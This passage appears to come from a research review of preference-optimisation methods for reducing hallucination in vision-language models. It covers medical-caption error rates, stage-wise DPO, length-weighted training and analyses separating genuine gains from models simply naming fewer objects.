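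Their expert review is more favourable to preference training. Two experts examined 40 captions and 40 reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. They counted a misreading as severe if it could seriously compromise later reasoning or diagnosis.

| Training of LLaVA-Med | Captions, severe | Captions, minor | Reports, severe | Reports, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 15.0% |
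| SFT | 85.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| DPO, errors added by GPT-4o | 50.0% | 30.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| MMedPO | 67.5% | 17.5% | 60.0% | 35.0% |

With 40 captions, a rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, so the difference between 50% and 85% is unlikely to be due to chance. The model apparently learned something from the rejected answers that it did not learn from good answers alone. Kim and colleagues emphasise that DPO mostly turned severe errors into minor ones. This is useful, but a model that severely misreads half the images is far from fit for clinical use.

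The experts found four recurring errors: naming the wrong type of image, confusing positions or sides of the body, naming the wrong body part, and being too vague about location. Kim and colleagues then built 10,000 preference pairs around these errors. For example, GPT-4o might change "right" to "left" in an otherwise identical answer, and the rejected image would show a similar finding on the other side.

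Training on these pairs raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions to about 45.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier version. Whether the objective compared answers, images or both made almost no difference (45.5%, 45.6% and 45.4%), so the choice of errors evidently mattered more than the objective. Accuracy rose from 49.8% before any training to about 69% on questions about the type of image, but only from 26.6% to about 36% on questions about sides and positions.

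Kim and colleagues did not include an important control, supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers in the new dataset. They selected examples that mention the type of image, the side or the body part, so training on the correct answers alone might have helped. They also tested the new models only on questions, so it is unclear whether targeted pairs would improve captions and reports.

### Harder questions and longer answers

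*Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026) describes a two-stage method for a model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on a large set of basic tasks, such as recognising objects and reading text. The second is DPO on a smaller, harder set, with questions about spatial relationships, hidden objects and false premises. Xu changes as little as possible in each rejected answer, so that it stays plausible. The "distribution shift" in the title is the change between these two training sets, not a move to a specialist field.

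Xu also gives more weight to long answers, using

$$w = e^{k(\ell-\mu)}$$

where $\ell$ is an answer's length, $\mu$ is the average length and *k* sets the strength of the effect. If *k* were 0.01, an answer 50 words longer than average would count about 1.65 times as much as an average one. Xu caps the weight so that a few very long answers cannot dominate, and pairs detailed chosen answers with similarly detailed rejected ones.

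The DPO stage was tested in 839 comparisons with the base model, on varied images such as rooms, outdoor scenes, food and plants. GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer better in 32.9% of cases and the base model's better in 24.7%, and rated most of the others equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick also scored the trained model higher, by 7.2 and 6.2 points. With this many comparisons, all three leads are unlikely to be due to chance.

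A preference for longer answers could explain these gains, though. The training deliberately made answers more detailed, and *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* found that model judges favour informative answers even when they are wrong. The comparison also does not separate the two training stages, so supervised fine-tuning may account for some of the improvement. Scores on DocVQA, VQA and MMBench rose by about a point, but Xu reports them for the model after the first stage, so they do not show how DPO affected general ability.

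### What could explain the gains

A trained model might do better on a new task because it uses the image better, its answers suit the test better, or it has had more training. Researchers can check how much the additional training contributes by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the chosen answers alone. In BPO, this produced less than a third of the gain from preference optimisation on MM-Vet. In the medical study, it produced most of the gain on short questions but did not reduce severe errors in captions.

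To check whether a model's answers merely suit the test better, a benchmark needs cases where the model's new behaviour is wrong. CP-Bench includes such cases by mixing true and false premises. If a test had contained only false premises, LLaVA's new tendency to doubt premises would have looked entirely like an improvement.

The most direct way to check whether a model uses an image is to remove it. If a gain on a new task disappears without the image, the model must be using the image. This check matters because reward models can learn to predict preferences from text alone. Guo and colleagues ran a test of this kind for mathematics problems, but the main comparisons for SIMA and STIC do not include one.

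In descriptions, a model may also make fewer errors because it names fewer objects. Lee (2026) tested this in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* on released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Lee made the original model more likely to choose the token that ends an answer, so that it stopped sooner, until its descriptions covered the same share of the objects present as a trained model's did.

On 500 COCO images, 14.4% of the original model's object mentions were false, compared with 3.4% for RLAIF-V. When the original model stopped early enough to match RLAIF-V's coverage, its false-mention rate was about 7.6%. Stopping early thus reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement without any training. The next table gives this percentage for three methods.

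| Method | First COCO set | Second COCO set | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 61% | 58% | 20% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77% | 61% | 64% |
| CSR | 86% | 74% | 103% |

Comparing captions of equal length would have missed most of this effect. On the first COCO set, CSR's captions averaged 75 words to the original model's 90, but they covered only 66.0% of the objects present, compared with 80.5%. Matching the length reproduced just 22% of CSR's improvement. CSR's answers also stayed fairly long in its own paper, but they may still have mentioned less.

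When Lee made the trained models write more, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage, and at least 94% of the additional mentions were of objects they had already named. So the models had not simply learned to stop early, and they seem to have become less likely to name further objects. This would help with descriptions, where a model can leave out anything doubtful, but not with questions that require an answer about a doubtful detail.

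RLAIF-V has the best evidence of a real improvement, since its coverage on AMBER hardly fell and earlier stopping reproduced only a fifth of its gain there. But the released model lost a total of 6.74 points on the general tests in the OViP comparison, so more accurate descriptions do not guarantee better answers on other tasks.
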